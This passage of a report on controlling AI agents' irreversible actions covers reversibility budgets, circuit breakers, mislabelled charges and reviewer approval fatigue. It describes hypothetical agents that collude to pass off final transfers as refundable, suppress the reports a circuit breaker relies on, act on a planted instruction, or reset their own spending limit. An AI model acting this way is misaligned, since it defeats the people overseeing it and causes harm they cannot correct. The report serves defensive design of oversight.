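Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. With instant information it did almost as well, and losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When its information was 50 time steps old, the length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Because a circuit breaker depends on detection, it can react only after the harmful actions have taken effect. It would be a poor choice for an agent that can delay or suppress the reports the breaker relies on.

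Although the budget was safe, it let through only 14 per cent of ordinary orders during the rush, compared with all of them beforehand. Once the budget was spent, ordinary orders had to wait too. Doubling it let more orders through but exceeded the loss limit in up to a third of runs. A separate allowance for approved exceptions restored 93 per cent of the activity after the rush, but added $75,000 in exposure, which somebody had knowingly accepted. The firm's agent would need a similar allowance during an attack, when it may have to replace hundreds of keys in an hour.

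The budget held, as expected, because its rule forbids overspending and the simulation gave it correct charges. A real budget would have to estimate its charges. The results show more about local checks, which fail even when every agent follows its rules.

### Wrong charges and shared causes

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested what happens when the charges are wrong:

| Error | Runs that exceeded the limit |
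|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Agents working together pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts recovery from 75 to 25 per cent | 59% |
| The same event, with new charges a tenth of the way through the rush | 39% |

In these runs the spending recorded in the ledger stayed within the budget, so nobody reading the ledger would have seen a problem. Overcharging is easier to notice because it blocks work. When charges were four times the right level, only 5 per cent of the proposed spending went ahead, and people would soon complain about that.

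The reversibility classes are an uncertain basis for charges. Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools with the help of AI. One of them then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7 per cent) matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 draft R1 labels and gave the other 30 tools a stricter class. This doesn't show which ratings were right, and the reviewer wasn't independent. But a firm that adopted the draft labels would let its agent act alone in many cases where the reviewer would not.

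Even in a well-understood tool, the usual way to undo an action can fail in some cases. The draft classified saving a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as R1. In tests, the documented way to undo a save worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge between two versions.

Correlated effects are harder to deal with than wrong labels, because each charge may be right on its own. At the firm, a hundred deletions might each count as restorable because the hosting company has a snapshot. If that snapshot is corrupt, all hundred are permanent. Agents also tend to act alike in the same circumstances. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's analysis of public test recordings, a single planted instruction produced the same outside effect in an average of 84 per cent of the runs that encountered it. The firm could charge more for each further action that relies on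 the same backup. It could also test the backup before counting anything as restorable.

### Approval fatigue

Most of these rules end with a request to a person, and people who receive many requests stop reading them. Classifying actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before every change. Saving copies of files beforehand, so that more edits would count as restorable, removed only one request. The classification did help on recordings of attacks, where it would have paused all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But all 11 extra cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

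Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what people do with such requests. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for:

| How the system handled permission | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Approved permanent deletion of an old timesheet |
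|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 40% | 35% |
| An AI model filtered the requests | 46% | 36% |
| Followed rules the participant had written | 67% | 59% |

People who wrote their own rules were the most permissive. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until they were busiest. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since nothing real was at stake. The study also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Still, a third of the people who saw every request approved a permanent deletion they hadn't asked for.

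The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar habits, such as clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched off the prompts or let the system approve everything. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

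Sending more actions to a reviewer for approval can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, reaching a minimum of 20 per cent at the 65th. In a set of 125 difficult actions, sending all of them to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64 per cent of them let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the exact figures are invented, so a firm can't use them to work out how many requests its own reviewer can handle. The firm would have to measure that, perhaps by occasionally including a request that the reviewer ought to refuse.

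A busy agent may make too many approval requests even if it makes them only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes ten actions a minute, or 14,400 a day, would make about 115 requests a day. Keeping a running total of small changes helps, because they can go through without individual approval and receive one careful review when they add up.

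*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the firm's officer, the prompt should also list what the principals will no longer be able to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from the approval. This is a reason for the firm's security officer to review these requests instead of the head of operations, who wants the work finished.

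### An agent that administers its own limit

In Sahoo's scheme, the agent keeps its own running total, although restrictions on a failing agent come from outside it and buyers are supposed to verify that nobody can bypass the budget. An agent with administrative privileges could reset the total, raise the limit or move an action into a milder class, perhaps for an ordinary reason such as clearing a counter that looks stuck. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's program sits below the agents, but at the firm it would run on a server that the operations agent administers. The limit, the list of classes and the running total must therefore all be outside the agent's authority, like any other root of trust.

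The program still has to recognise what each action does. This is easier for a purchase order, which has a price and a type, than for the system commands an operations agent mostly uses, because one command can start a script that does almost anything. If the program treats every unrecognised command as irreversible, the agent will stop constantly, but if it guesses, it will misclassify some commands. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their tests don't show reliable classification of arbitrary code or scripts.

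A limit is often easier to set in the system that carries out the action. The hosting company can refuse to delete a snapshot less than 30 days old without understanding the agent's script. It could instead accept the request, notify both principals, and wait seven days before deleting the snapshot. The delay gives them time to cancel an otherwise irreversible action and, unlike a prompt, requires no attention when nothing is wrong. Delays work well for deletions and access changes, but they don't help with a leaked password or an urgent payment.

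### Setting the threshold

The firm can start by requiring explicit approval for any change that would remove the last clean path for a correcting step, even if the running total is zero. To set a limit for other changes, it could replay the agent's past few months of work and see how often different limits would have stopped the agent. If ordinary months used between 0.2 and 0.45, a total limit of 0.6 would have interrupted none of them. A limit of 0.3 would have interrupted many, and the officer would have become used to clicking "allow".

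Replaying past activity shows only how much work the limit would have prevented. To test its protection, the principals could apply a plausible series of harmful changes to a copy of the system and find the point at which they can no longer correct the agent in time. The limit should be well below that point. If normal work needs a limit too close to it, the agent has too much authority over the means of correction, and changing the number won't help.

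When the evidence is unclear, scores should err on the high side, because the firm will notice work that stops but may not notice damage that the budget missed. Raising the limit changes the means of correction, so it should need approval from several people.

The firm has to make these decisions itself even if it adopts a published scale. Waghmare and Sufi describe their classes as draft judgements, Sahoo says that the scores still need calibration against real agents, and Turan chose how heavily to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. Small differences in such judgements can change the outcome. If the firm had scored each of the five changes at 0.12 instead of 0.15, their total would have been exactly 0.6, and the agent could have made all of them without asking anyone.
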